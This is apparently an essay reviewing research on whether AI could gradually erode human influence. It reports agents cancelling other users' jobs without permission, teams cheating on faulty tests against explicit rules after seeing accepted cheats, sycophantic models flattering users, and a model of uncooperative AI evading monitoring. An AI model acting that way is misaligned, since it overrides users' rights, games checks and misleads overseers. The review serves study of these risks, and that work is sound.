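Communication helped, as the objection would predict, but the teams still achieved less than half as much as the single agent. Larger teams also had more idle members. With Sonnet 5, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of 16.

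The problem was often easy to fix. Paliskara and colleagues added a leader with no jobs of its own and told it to rank the work by value. With four or eight users, teams with this leader did better than the single agent, even when the leader could only give advice. In a simulated clinic, better instructions raised the share of urgent cases that Opus 5's team handled successfully from 70.5% to 95.3%. One agent acting for everyone handled 84.3% successfully.

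A good result for the group could also leave some users worse off. Agents based on GPT and Qwen models often cancelled or cut back other users' jobs without permission, and their teams usually scored higher when they did.

Similar advisers can also make similar mistakes. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026), agents that received the same warning kept avoiding a road that had been less crowded, even after long journeys on the other one. The researchers attribute this to similar models reacting to shared information. When they enabled reasoning in the main model, the warning still steered agents away from the road, but no group got stuck avoiding it. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) found that groups of nine agents wasted less capacity when each agent received a different number than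 when all received the same one. If millions of people had the same adviser, a little variety in its advice might help them all.

### Shared responsibility and shared cheating

Coordination can fail even when all the agents work for the same user. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, asked agents to build software that would decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was meant to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. It couldn't do both, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. It had to treat at least 27 of them at $4,000 each, and even if it discharged the other 73 patients at $500 each, the average would be $1,445.

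The researchers compared a single agent with a team of a manager and eight programmers, using the same Claude model for every agent in each comparison. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team than for the single agent. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and no more than about five for the remaining two. But on a second task, recommending news without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points. More capable models therefore weren't consistently better or worse at working in teams.

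Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished software, notice that it would harm patients or try to fix it. Differences in these three behaviours accounted for 84% of the average gap, though they explained the news results less well. Reviews by other agents didn't reliably help. The best remedy was to write down the safety requirements and put one agent in charge of meeting them.

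The two goals conflicted, so the team's choice was a tradeoff rather than simply a mistake. It saved money but sacrificed patients' lives, and the researchers judged it against the choice a single agent would have made. The result is still what Kulveit and colleagues would expect, because the group gave safety less weight even though no agent was trying to cause harm.

Cheating can spread through a group too. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents had to solve programming problems that each included a faulty test, which they could pass only by cheating. Their instructions forbade this. In one experiment, 7% of agents cheated when working alone, 4% cheated after seeing only honest work from teammates, and 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted.

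Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. The share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds, but warnings from honest agents kept the share to 12%. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others. In the networks, the habit didn't carry over to a second problem, on which all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

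The experiment casts doubt on the objection because an adviser that is honest when tested alone may become less honest after seeing what other advisers get away with. It isn't an example of obedient AI producing a bad result, since these agents broke an explicit rule.

### From small groups of agents to whole societies

Together, these experiments give good reason to doubt that well-behaved agents will form a well-behaved group, but much less reason to think that the group's failures would last. The researchers could change the instructions or appoint a leader, and every agent had to accept the change. A country can do something similar by setting up a regulator, but no regulator has that kind of authority over every country.

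The experiments also left out much of what holds societies together, such as courts, reputations and long experience of working with the same people. Adding these might make agents cooperate better. But the experiments also lacked the competitive pressure that Critch and Hendrycks describe, so a team that spent more on safety didn't lose its customers to a team that spent less.

None of the studies tested the kind of adviser described in the objection, because nobody asked the agents to protect people's long-term influence. In a closer test, each member of a simulated society would have a loyal adviser and could profit from handing decisions to AI. Researchers would then check whether the advisers warned the members and helped them agree on limits. The test would also have to run long enough to show whether people who had given up too much control could get it back.

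## What happens to votes and purchases when AI shapes what people want

Even a loyal AI adviser has to go by what its user wants, and talking to the adviser may change those wants. Elections and markets have the same weakness. A government with an unpopular policy loses votes, and a company with a bad product loses sales. This feedback helps correct mistakes, but only if people's wants are partly independent of the government or company they are judging. If AI can shift people's wants toward what they already get, approval can rise without any improvement in policies or products.

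As an illustration with invented figures, put a policy on a scale from 0 to 100, such as how closely the police may monitor citizens. The policy stands at 80 and voters want 20, so an opposition party could win votes by promising to lower it. But suppose voters get their news and advice from AI services that favour the government, and each year their wants move 10% of the remaining distance towards the policy. After *t* years, the gap between the policy and what voters want is

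60 × 0.9^*t*

The gap between the policy and what voters want halves about every 6.6 years (ln 2 ÷ −ln 0.9). After 20 years, with the policy unchanged, voters want almost 73 and the gap is about 7 points.

A pollster who asked voters only how satisfied they were would get the same answers if the government had instead moved the policy 10% of the way towards 20 each year. Someone who tracked both the policy and what voters wanted could tell the two cases apart, but still wouldn't know why voters had changed their minds. Voters might have learned that monitoring prevents terrorism, in which case the change could be democracy working well.

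### When a change in wants is a problem

Kulveit and colleagues concede in a footnote that culture shapes people's preferences as well as reflecting them. Their example is the modern Western ideal of individual freedom, which many earlier cultures would have found wrong or incomprehensible. They argue that one can still study how different cultures affect people's welfare. But elsewhere they define alignment as the degree to which a system gives people what they want. If AI changed people's wants and then satisfied them, alignment would improve under that definition. To call the result a loss, they need another standard, such as people's welfare or what people would have wanted without AI's influence.

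Philosophers discussed this problem long before AI. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) cites Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum on adaptive preferences, which people form by adjusting to what is available to them. For example, a girl in a village where no girls go to school may say she doesn't want to go, and a survey would count her as satisfied. This is a reason to ask why people want what they say they want, but it doesn't make all influence suspect. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) points out that institutions often shape preferences deliberately, as health services do when they discourage smoking, and that many people consider this necessary.

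One way to separate good influence from bad is to ask how people's preferences changed. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) argues that people have preferences about how their preferences change. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) contrasts self-development, in which people choose to gain knowledge or experience that changes them, with manipulation, in which someone else changes them without their permission. By this test, voters who accepted more monitoring after reading the evidence on both sides changed their minds legitimately, while those whose news service hid the evidence against it did not. Many cases are harder to classify, since people seldom give permission for a friend's opinions or a school's lessons to change them.

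Advertisers, churches and schools have influenced people for centuries without making elections pointless, so AI's influence would have to differ from theirs in some important way to do that. It might differ in scale, because a single model can talk to millions of people at once. AI could also tailor what it tells each person in private, where nobody else can dispute it. And the people who benefit from its influence could be the ones voters and customers are supposed to judge.

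The work on adaptive preferences suggests that losing alternatives may matter most. The girl in the village might change her mind if she met women who had gone to school. If AI systems that all shared one outlook wrote the news, taught the lessons and gave the advice, voters might never come across a good case for setting the policy at 20.

### A formal version of the problem

In most attempts to align AI, developers treat what a person wants as a fixed reward function, a rule that scores each outcome, and train a system to earn the highest total. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) let the rule change with the person's state of mind. In their model, the AI's actions can affect that state of mind, so the system can raise its score by changing the person.

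In one of their examples, an AI system can either show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob dislikes conspiracy theories and scores the first one −100. But it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores each later one +100. If doing nothing scores zero, then *n* rounds of conspiracy theories score

−100 + 100 × (*n* − 1)

This is positive from the third round onwards. A system that plans at least three rounds ahead and tries to maximise the score Bob gives at each moment will therefore convert him. The original Bob would never have wanted this, even if he were to become a conspiracy theorist, but the new Bob wants it to continue.

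Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of deciding which wants should count. They found each one either risked encouraging influence people might not want or made the system too cautious to be very useful.

| Which wants count | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Those the person has at each moment | The AI makes the person easier to please |
| Those the person has at the end | The AI can change the person in any way that wins approval afterwards |
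| Those the person had at the start | The AI holds the person to views they might have outgrown |
| Those the person would have had without the AI | The AI can't help the person improve on them |
| Those at each moment, if the AI leaves their development unchanged | The AI may be able to do almost nothing |
| Those at each moment, with no planning ahead | The AI is less capable, and clickbait still pays |
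| One set that somebody picks as correct | Somebody has to pick it |
| Every set the person could come to have, all of which must accept the AI's behaviour as no worse than inaction | Doing nothing may be the only behaviour that passes |

Elections resemble the first row, since voters judge a government by what they want on polling day, and customer reviews resemble the second. Judging by what people wanted at the start isn't obviously better, because a country that had done so in 1900 might never have given women the vote. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic. They note that people usually manage to help friends whose wishes change, even without a theory of how to do it.

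Carroll and colleagues decide whether an AI system has influenced someone by comparing how the person's wants developed with how they would have developed if the system had done nothing. Nobody can observe the second case for a whole country, but researchers can approximate it on a small scale by having some people talk to a persuasive chatbot and others talk to a chatbot about something unrelated.

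### How far chatbots move political opinions, and for how long

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest such test. In three experiments, 76,977 adults in the UK each talked to one of 19 models about political issues drawn from a set of 707. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Compared with people who had no persuasive conversation, participants moved an average of 9.4 points on a 100-point scale towards the view the model was arguing for. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

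Giving models information about the person added only about 0.4 points, so tailoring seems to matter much less than many people fear, at least in short conversations. The models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information, some of it false. When researchers told a newer version of GPT-4o to focus on facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

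*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled people, including 56 elite competitive debaters. The debaters chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation, but the AI still moved opinions 4.6 points further. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while they wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had since been coached. Participants were very bad at noticing falsehoods. Whether they thought their partner had made things up had almost no relation to how much of what they read was inaccurate.

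Most of the effect wore off. The researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, a median of ten months after the conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to an undetectable 0.4. In a separate test, AI persuaded people to give more of a £1 bonus to charity than professional fundraisers did. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

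Repetition could make up for some of this fading. Suppose a monthly conversation moves someone by 10 points, 40% of the effect survives each month, and the effects simply add up. Just before each new conversation, the person would eventually stand

4 + 1.6 + 0.64 + … ≈ 6.7 points

from where they started. Real effects may not add up so neatly, since people could tire of hearing the same case or run out of room to move. But someone who consults an AI system every day gives it far more opportunities than these experiments did.

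Choices between candidates have moved less than opinions on issues. Scientific American describes an experiment in which more than 2,000 US adults talked to an AI system that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. According to *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary in *Nature*, conversations favouring a candidate raised support by around 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale, more than political advertising usually does. About a third of the effect remained after a month. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, so Nature Asia (2025) cautions that the results may not carry over to real politics.

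### Flattery and personal advice

People may also let AI influence them because they enjoy its answers. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. When given web forum posts where readers had agreed that the writer was in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time.

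Cheng and colleagues then asked 800 people to discuss a real conflict from their own lives with either a flattering or a more critical AI system. After eight rounds of conversation, those who had used the flattering system rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also trusted the system more and were keener to use it again. One possible explanation in the 2025 preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues is that the flattering system was less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view. The participants answered straight after the conversation, so the experiment doesn't show how long the effect lasted.

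Markets are supposed to discourage bad advice because customers who receive it go elsewhere. Here, they preferred the adviser that made them worse at judging their own behaviour. A company that changed its product to raise their ratings would make it more flattering.

Sharma and colleagues' study of Claude conversations suggests how often something similar happens outside experiments. In their sample from one week in December 2025, the most common severe problem was a risk of distorting the user's view of reality, for example by confirming a delusion. This appeared in 0.076% of conversations. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software. The AI seldom invented things and more often agreed too readily with what the user already believed.

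Users seemed to have adopted a false belief in 0.048% of conversations and to have acted against their own values in 0.018%. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a regretted action got less approval than average, while those with an adopted false belief got more. The ratings therefore favoured conversations that had harmed users without their noticing.

Sharma and colleagues found no case in the weekly sample where AI had clearly distorted someone's value judgements. But they could detect this only if the user recognised it in the same conversation, and a person whose values had changed might see nothing wrong. Their figures also come from one company's product and can't show whether the people affected would have found the same encouragement from a friend or a search engine.

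### Why the influence may stay limited

The experiments give sceptics considerable support. A change of 2 or 3 points in support for a well-known candidate, most of which fades within a month, is far from control over what voters want, though it could still decide a close election. The larger effects come from paid participants who gave a chatbot their attention for around ten minutes, and few people choose to argue with a chatbot about housing policy in their free time. Hackenburg and colleagues note that how many people a message reaches may matter more than how persuasive it is. Limited reach is a weaker objection for personal advice, which people seek out.

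Existing loyalties could also stop a drift in wants before it went far. In the voting illustration, suppose friends, habit and rival parties pull voters' wants 30% of the way back to 20 each year, while AI still pulls them 10% of the way to 80. Their wants settle at 35, where the two pulls cancel at 4.5 points a year each. The gap between wants and policy never falls below 45, so the opposition still has plenty of votes to win. If AI also weakened the pull back to 20, for instance by replacing some of those friends, voters' wants would settle closer to the policy.

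Learning to distrust anything a machine says seems to offer less protection. Hackenburg and colleagues report that labelling messages as AI-generated hasn't been found to make them less persuasive. In one of Cheng and colleagues' experiments, flattery had much the same effect whether participants thought it came from a person or from AI. Jedlička lists reactance, in which people resist pressure because they resent it, among the mechanisms that gradual accounts leave out. The findings on labelling and flattery don't rule out reactance over several years, especially if a scandal made people angry at a particular company and they began to organise against it.

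Rival AI systems are probably a better safeguard. If each party has an equally persuasive chatbot, their effects may largely cancel out, and voters may hear more from both sides. Cheap persuasion could also help a small charity compete with a rich one. But Hackenburg and colleagues point out that equal access would still leave power with the companies that build the models, since they can decide which positions a model will argue for. Competition also works only when the competitors want different things. Two AI companies might support different parties on tax, but if both would profit from voters wanting fewer limits on AI, neither has a commercial reason to build a chatbot that argues for more limits.

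## Whether gradual delegation to AI can be reversed

An existential catastrophe has to be permanent, so accounts of gradual catastrophe have to explain why people who had lost much of their influence to AI would fail if they noticed and tried to regain it.

Proponents of these arguments suggest four reasons why gradual delegation to AI might not be reversible. People may have lost the skills to do the work themselves, or may depend on systems too complex for anyone to replace. A country or company that withdraws alone may lose out to rivals that don't. And strikes and revolt, which people have used as a last resort, may no longer work. Any of these could make a reversal slow and expensive, but that is far from making it impossible.

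### Lost skills

The best-known evidence that AI can weaken people's skills comes from colonoscopies in Poland. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), writing in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, studied four centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In the three months before the centres introduced AI, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of examinations (226 of 795). In the three months afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of the examinations they did without AI (145 of 648).

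If the AI caused the drop, experienced doctors lost about a fifth of their detection rate within months. But the researchers compared two periods and didn't randomly assign doctors to use AI, so the patients may have differed. The centres also carried out far more colonoscopies in total after the AI arrived, and tired doctors may miss more. The researchers also didn't test whether the doctors would recover if they stopped using AI, which matters most for whether the loss can be reversed.

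EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* describes an April 2026 report by a Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) working group that studied more than 20 companies in four groups of industries. Where these companies used AI, workers spent more time supervising automated systems and less operating processes by hand, but the working group found no consistent pattern in how AI changed the skills workers needed.

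Moving workers into supervision could still cause trouble later. EconoTimes also reports on an August 2026 position paper by Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi, who argue that long periods of automation may erode the skills that supervisors need. A worker who used to run a chemical process by hand can probably tell when the software is running it badly, but their successor may never have run it and so may not notice.

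People can relearn a skill as long as somebody still has it. The US Naval Academy stopped teaching officers to navigate by the stars in the late 1990s, because satellite navigation was much easier, and started again in 2015 because an enemy might disable the satellites. Merchant officers had kept learning the method, and textbooks still covered it. How long such a recovery stays easy depends partly on the length of a career. Suppose a country stops training radiologists, and its existing ones are spread evenly across 35-year careers. After 20 years, about 43% of them would still be working and could teach others, but after 35 years all of them would have retired.

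If people lost a skill by delegating it to AI, they could work it out again from books and practice, as their predecessors once did. Lost skills are therefore a weak reason to expect permanent disempowerment, but they would be dangerous in an emergency, because patients can't wait ten years for new doctors to be trained.

### Systems too complex to replace

Jedlička uses railway gauge, the distance between the rails, as an example of lock-in, where an early choice becomes hard to undo because so much else depends on it. The Gauge Act of 1846 settled a "gauge war" between British railways. In the United States, the Union's victory in the Civil War helped one standard replace more than twenty incompatible gauges. Jedlička thinks early decisions about how to build and train AI could shape later systems in the same way.

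Railway gauges show that a choice can last for a long time without being technically the best. But they also show that lock-in can be reversed, since some railways switched to the standard gauge after starting with another. Britain's Great Western Railway kept its broad gauge until 1892. Railways in the southern United States agreed on a date and, over about two days in 1886, moved one rail inward on more than 11,000 miles of track.

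They could do this because everyone understood the old system and the new one, and the job was much the same on every mile. Replacing an AI system that had run a country's payments for 20 years might be much harder, because nobody might have a full description of what it did. Engineers could run a replacement alongside it until they trusted the results, though they would have to pay for both. If the systems were too complex for people to check, the engineers would also need other, trustworthy AI to check them.

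### A model of AI that oversees AI

EleutherAI, an AI research group, tried in 2026 to put numbers on this problem. Its model covers the AI work that goes into building the next generation of AI. Some of this work is cooperative, meaning that it helps people oversee and correct later systems. The rest is uncooperative, so it makes later systems harder to oversee and tends to produce more work like itself. The result depends mainly on four quantities:

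- **Leakage** is how much of the cooperative work produces uncooperative AI by accident.
- **Self-propagation** is how well uncooperative work reproduces itself, compared with cooperative work.
- **Observation** is how much uncooperative behaviour overseers can detect. It rises as monitoring improves and falls as AI becomes more complex or learns to evade it.
- **Repair** is how quickly overseers fix what they detect.

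A simplified version shows how these combine. Ignore human labour, and suppose that both kinds of work reproduce equally well. Let *q* be the uncooperative share of AI work, ℓ the leakage and *f* the fraction of uncooperative work that overseers catch and put right. The share stops changing when

*q* = (1 − *f*) × [ℓ(1 − *q*) + *q*]

which gives

*q* = (1 − *f*)ℓ ÷ [1 − (1 − *f*)(1 − ℓ)]

If leakage is 5%, *q* settles at about 5% when overseers fix half of the uncooperative work, 17% when they fix a fifth, and 31% when they fix a tenth. If they fix none, *q* climbs to 100%.

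In this version, a society where *q* had reached 31% could bring it back down to 5% just by fixing more. Recovery is harder in the full model because *f* depends on *q*. Cooperative AI does much of the monitoring and uncooperative AI works on evading it, so a society that waits has fewer trustworthy systems to recover with. Human overseers also matter less as AI does more work.

EleutherAI starts the full model with an uncooperative share of 5% and treats anything above 10% as high risk, a threshold it admits is somewhat arbitrary. With its central estimates, the share settles at about 25%. It would stay below 10% with roughly three times as much monitoring, repairs about six times as fast, or half the estimated leakage.

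These results depend heavily on the assumption that all misbehaviour by AI tends to reproduce itself. EleutherAI says this isn't true today but expects it to become closer to true. If only a tenth of misbehaviour reproduced itself, the uncooperative share would end up around 1.5%. The group also had only weak evidence for several other important quantities, including leakage.

The model is of little help in judging whether people could recover from a bad position. It keeps policy fixed, so nobody responds to rising misbehaviour by moving money from building AI to controlling it. It also leaves out AI that fights back. EleutherAI considers the model less informative above the 10% line, where most attempts at reversal would have to begin.

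It may be more useful as a warning system. The uncooperative share stayed low in 35% of the simulated futures. It stayed low in 60% of those where observed misbehaviour was no higher than today's when AI was contributing as much as people to AI development, and in 29% of those where observed misbehaviour was higher. But for every future in which the share stayed low, there was another in which it didn't, even though observed misbehaviour in the two stayed within two percentage points. Low observed misbehaviour therefore wouldn't prove that people were safe.

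EleutherAI leaves gradual disempowerment out of the model's scope. AI could cooperate fully with its overseers and still take the jobs that give most people their influence.

### Withdrawing while rivals continue

Even a society that could replace its AI systems might not be able to afford it. Suppose AI lets a country produce 30% more than it could without AI. Giving up AI would cost the country 23% of its output. If AI later lets the country produce three times what it could without AI, giving it up would cost 67%. The cost of giving up AI rises as AI improves, even if people's skills stay the same.

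Competition between countries makes delegation to AI harder to reverse. Kulveit and colleagues warn that if some countries give up the benefits of AI to protect human influence, the most powerful economies may end up being those where people have the least influence. They therefore expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps unless countries coordinate.

Countries have coordinated a withdrawal before, when the Montreal Protocol of 1987 led them to phase out chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. The protocol restricted trade in those chemicals with countries outside the agreement, which gave those countries a reason to join. But manufacturers could find substitutes fairly cheaply, and refrigerators still worked with a different coolant. A country that gave up AI might have nothing nearly as good to replace it with.

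Jedlička expects countries to adopt AI at different speeds because their laws and institutions differ. This would help a later reversal if some countries kept people in important roles and could show others how to do it. It would help much less if those countries had become too poor or weak for anyone to copy.

### Whether owners could take control back

People might not need to withdraw from AI if they still owned it, since owners can replace managers they dislike. Beren Millidge (2024), in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, doubts that ownership would be enough. Before the Industrial Revolution, landed aristocrats owned most of the capital and controlled politics. Industry needed huge investments, so they seemed well placed to dominate it too, but within 100 to 200 years they had become minor players at best.

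Millidge gives several reasons why landowners lost ground to industrialists. The most valuable capital changed from land to factories and railways, and new companies that the landowners didn't own captured most of the growth. Because only the industrialists knew what a factory site was worth, the rents they paid left them with profits to reinvest. Investors also had less say over a company than the people running it. Buying a little of everything wouldn't solve the problem, because even today nobody can buy a share of every start-up.

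For these reasons, Millidge argues that the original owners' share of the economy will shrink unless they capture all of the new value. If the economy grows by 10% a year and their holdings grow 99% as fast, their share takes about 760 years to halve. If their holdings grow only half as fast as the economy, it takes about 15 years. Millidge thinks they probably capture less than half of the new value today, which would put them much closer to the 15-year case.

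But the history doesn't fit this explanation very well. *Trajectories of Aristocratic Wealth, 1858–2018* (2022) used records of what British hereditary peers left when they died. Their average wealth didn't fall in the late nineteenth century, even relative to other people's, and serious decline began only with the Second World War. Rich businessmen who became peers raised the average, which hid some decline between the wars, and the records omit much of the wealth that families held in trusts. Still, newer business peers eventually lost ground too, so the study attributes the decline more to post-war politics and taxation than to the landowners' way of life.

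The peers had already lost much of their political power. According to The New York Review of Books, 394 of the 652 members of the House of Commons in 1880 came from the nobility or gentry, but between the world wars barely a tenth came from the landed interest. Millidge expects the opposite order with AI, with people's economic power fading fairly quickly while their political power lasts longer. The British case suggests that owners can stay rich long after a new kind of capital appears, but may not stay rich for long once other people control taxation.

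The parallel also depends on whose interests AI serves. Industrialists wanted money and power for themselves. One reader of *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* argued that well-aligned AI would be like industrialists and workers devoted to making the aristocrats richer. People would then probably keep most of their capital. The aristocrats also always belonged to the human economy. They could go into business or marry into it, as many did, and they could live as ordinary citizens if they lost everything.

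### When strikes and revolt stop working

Even people with no property or vote have been able to rebel. Kulveit and colleagues think AI could remove this last resort by replacing soldiers who might refuse orders and by helping governments predict and suppress unrest.

Some rulers have lost power to the forces they relied on. In the 1240s the sultan of Egypt, al-Salih Ayyub, bought large numbers of enslaved young men, known as Mamluks, and trained them as an elite army. He expected soldiers with no local family or land to be more loyal than his relatives and their followers. He died in 1249 while French crusaders were invading. The next year the Mamluks killed his son and took the throne, and Mamluk sultans ruled until the Ottomans defeated them in 1517.

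The Mamluks show that a ruler can delegate force for good reasons and accidentally create a new ruling class. But the Mamluks had ambitions of their own, so they are a better parallel for Christiano's influence-seeking AI than for an obedient automated army. An obedient army would leave the sultan in power and make rebellion harder for his subjects. The Mamluks also depended on Egyptian farmers and merchants for food and pay.

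The Ottomans later reversed a similar mistake. The Janissaries, their elite infantry, killed one sultan in 1622 and helped depose another in 1807 after he had tried to build a rival army. In 1826 Sultan Mahmud II gained the support of gunners and religious leaders, then turned his artillery on the Janissaries' barracks and abolished the corps. A government trying to take power back from an automated army would also need some other force, and it might be able to build one only with AI.

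Oil states are a more modern test of what happens when a government depends less on its people. *The Political Resource Curse* (Wiens, Poast and Clark, 2014) studied 166 countries between 1816 and 2006. Autocracies that came to rely more on oil and other natural resources were less likely to become democracies, but greater reliance had no appreciable effect on whether existing democracies survived. Norway, for instance, already had strong democratic institutions when it found oil.

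This is encouraging for democracies that adopt AI, because it suggests that well-established institutions can survive when the state depends somewhat less on taxpayers. But Norway still needed Norwegians to staff its courts, police and army. Some researchers also doubt that oil harms democracy at all. Andersen and Ross discuss a 2011 study by Haber and Menaldo that found no such effect in data going back to 1800.

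The process seems to reverse when the oil starts to run out. *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* (Andersen, Hamang and Ross, 2022) followed 36 countries whose production had peaked and then fallen for at least ten years. Ten years after the peak, 33 of them were more democratic. Many other countries were also becoming more democratic in those decades, so a better measure is their change relative to the overall trend among these oil producers. After 15 years, that was about 9 percentage points on a standard democracy index, though the 36 countries remained much less democratic than countries without oil.

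Government revenue fell soon after the peak, while protests for democracy increased and elections became more competitive. State violence didn't increase, which Andersen and colleagues take to mean that governments were unable or unwilling to crack down. They are cautious about claiming causation, but we would expect this pattern if rulers who lose other income need their citizens again.

The government's source of income in those countries ran down on its own, but income from AI would probably keep growing. A government with automated police could also crack down more cheaply than one that had to pay officers out of a shrinking budget.

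### Persuading whoever is in charge

People who can't force a change may still be able to persuade those in power. Kulveit and colleagues compare the possible future of human culture to that of many Indigenous cultures in North America. In some ways these cultures are more vibrant than ever. Artists have better tools, knowledge spreads through digital media and ties between tribes are stronger. But they have little influence over the countries around them.

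The comparison with Indigenous peoples shows that a culture can flourish and still be marginal, so lively human art and music wouldn't prove that people were in control. But it is a poor guide to how people might lose control by gradually handing their affairs to helpful AI, because settlers and governments took much of Indigenous peoples' land by war, fraud and broken treaties, and disease killed a large part of the population.

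Some of these losses have been partly reversed. Māori in New Zealand lost land after the Treaty of Waitangi. In 1975 the government set up a tribunal to investigate breaches of the treaty, and later governments returned some land and paid compensation. Māori had protested for years, but they were a minority, so they also needed a written agreement, courts that took it seriously and other New Zealanders who could be moved by an appeal to justice. If AI systems ran a country, such an appeal could work only if developers had built the systems to respond to it.

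### Keeping a way back

In most of these reversals, someone had kept an alternative working. Merchant officers could still navigate by the stars, the sultan had his gunners, and oil states had citizens to tax. California could bar Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways in November 2026 without closing the roads, because people still drove. Keeping these alternatives didn't take much planning, because every earlier society depended on people to do most of its work and so always had people to fall back on.

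A heavily automated society would have to deliberately maintain and fund alternatives to AI. For example, a hospital might require doctors to do one colonoscopy in five without AI, even if they found slightly fewer adenomas in those procedures. Competition would put pressure on the hospital to drop the requirement, because it would bear the cost every year and might never need the doctors' ability to work without AI.

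To avoid the need for a reversal, Millidge proposes that people use AI freely for limited tasks but never let it pursue long-term goals independently of human instructions. Millidge thinks this is feasible because businesses have little reason to build fully independent agents when controllable ones are just as useful. A reader of *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* disagreed, arguing that AI, like an employee, is worth more if it can work coherently towards long-term goals. The reader therefore feared that financial incentives would make long-term agents inevitable, but doubted that such agents had to be harder to control.

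## Whether people and governments would notice and push back

Doctors who can still work without AI are a safeguard only if someone decides to rely on them again. The natural objection to the gradual accounts is that a slow process leaves many chances to make such decisions. A sudden takeover might be over in days, but a loss of influence spread over 30 years would span at least seven US presidential elections, as well as strikes, lawsuits and budget votes, and people could use any of these to change course.

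### The checkpoints argument

In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, published in Noema magazine in July 2023, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two other AI researchers argue that a superintelligent AI is very unlikely to wipe out humanity, partly because it would depend on people for energy, chips and networks. Before it could do without people, mining, shipping, power plants, chip factories and data centres would have to run automatically. They expect this to take a long time, since robotics is advancing more slowly than software, and each major step would give people a "natural checkpoint" at which to intervene. They see another checkpoint in weapons, because AI could control weapons of mass destruction only if governments built autonomous ones. They conclude that people would see the danger coming, and so needn't make it a global priority yet.

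*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) formalizes the argument that people can prevent a catastrophe because they can intervene at each of several checkpoints a dangerous superintelligence has to pass. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues doubt that any checkpoint would help once a superintelligence existed, because it could make money on financial markets, manipulate people, hack into weapons systems and hide copies of itself.

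They see more promise in the decision whether to build such a system. But people would have to recognise that a system would be dangerous, and then agree that nobody should build it. Developers have often failed to predict what new models can do, and companies have commercial reasons to play down risks. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, where Uuk works, called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and no leading laboratory joined.

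Both works are about superintelligence and extinction, so the argument needs adapting before it applies to a gradual loss of influence. It becomes stronger in one way, because obedient AI wouldn't hack or hide, and people could still switch it off at a late checkpoint if they were willing to accept the consequences.

One weakness in the argument that people and governments would push back is that many of the points where they could intervene would be hard to see. A government knows when it is building an autonomous nuclear force, but nobody votes on whether to have a fully automated economy. A mine buys driverless trucks, a port buys automatic cranes and an accounting firm stops hiring graduates, and none of them is deciding about the economy as a whole. Richards and colleagues also point out that governments can pass only so many laws each year. They use this to argue against prioritizing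 extinction risk, but it also limits how many of these points a government can act on.

### Why many chances may not be enough

The formal argument concludes only that people *can* stop the process. How likely they are to do so depends on whether the same thing stops them every time. Suppose there are 20 checkpoints, and people have a 10% chance of halting the process at each. If these chances are independent, the process gets past all 20 with a probability of

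0.9²⁰ ≈ 12%

Now suppose there is a 50% chance that competition is too strong for anyone to halt the process at any checkpoint, and a 50% chance that it is weak enough to give people a 20% chance at each one. The average chance per checkpoint is still 10%, but the process now gets through with a probability of

0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8²⁰ ≈ 51%

Adding more checkpoints would hardly reduce this figure.

Kulveit and colleagues think people and governments would face shared obstacles to pushing back. Each step towards relying on AI benefits whoever takes it, pressure in one institution spreads to others, and a remedy such as state payments can leave people with less power in other areas. Governments may also use AI to influence culture, which could make it harder for people to organise.

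American politics shows some sign of this spillover. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report a forecast that AI-related spending on the 2028 election campaign will far exceed that on the 2026 midterms. But the money may not all support the same policies, because AI companies disagree about regulation.

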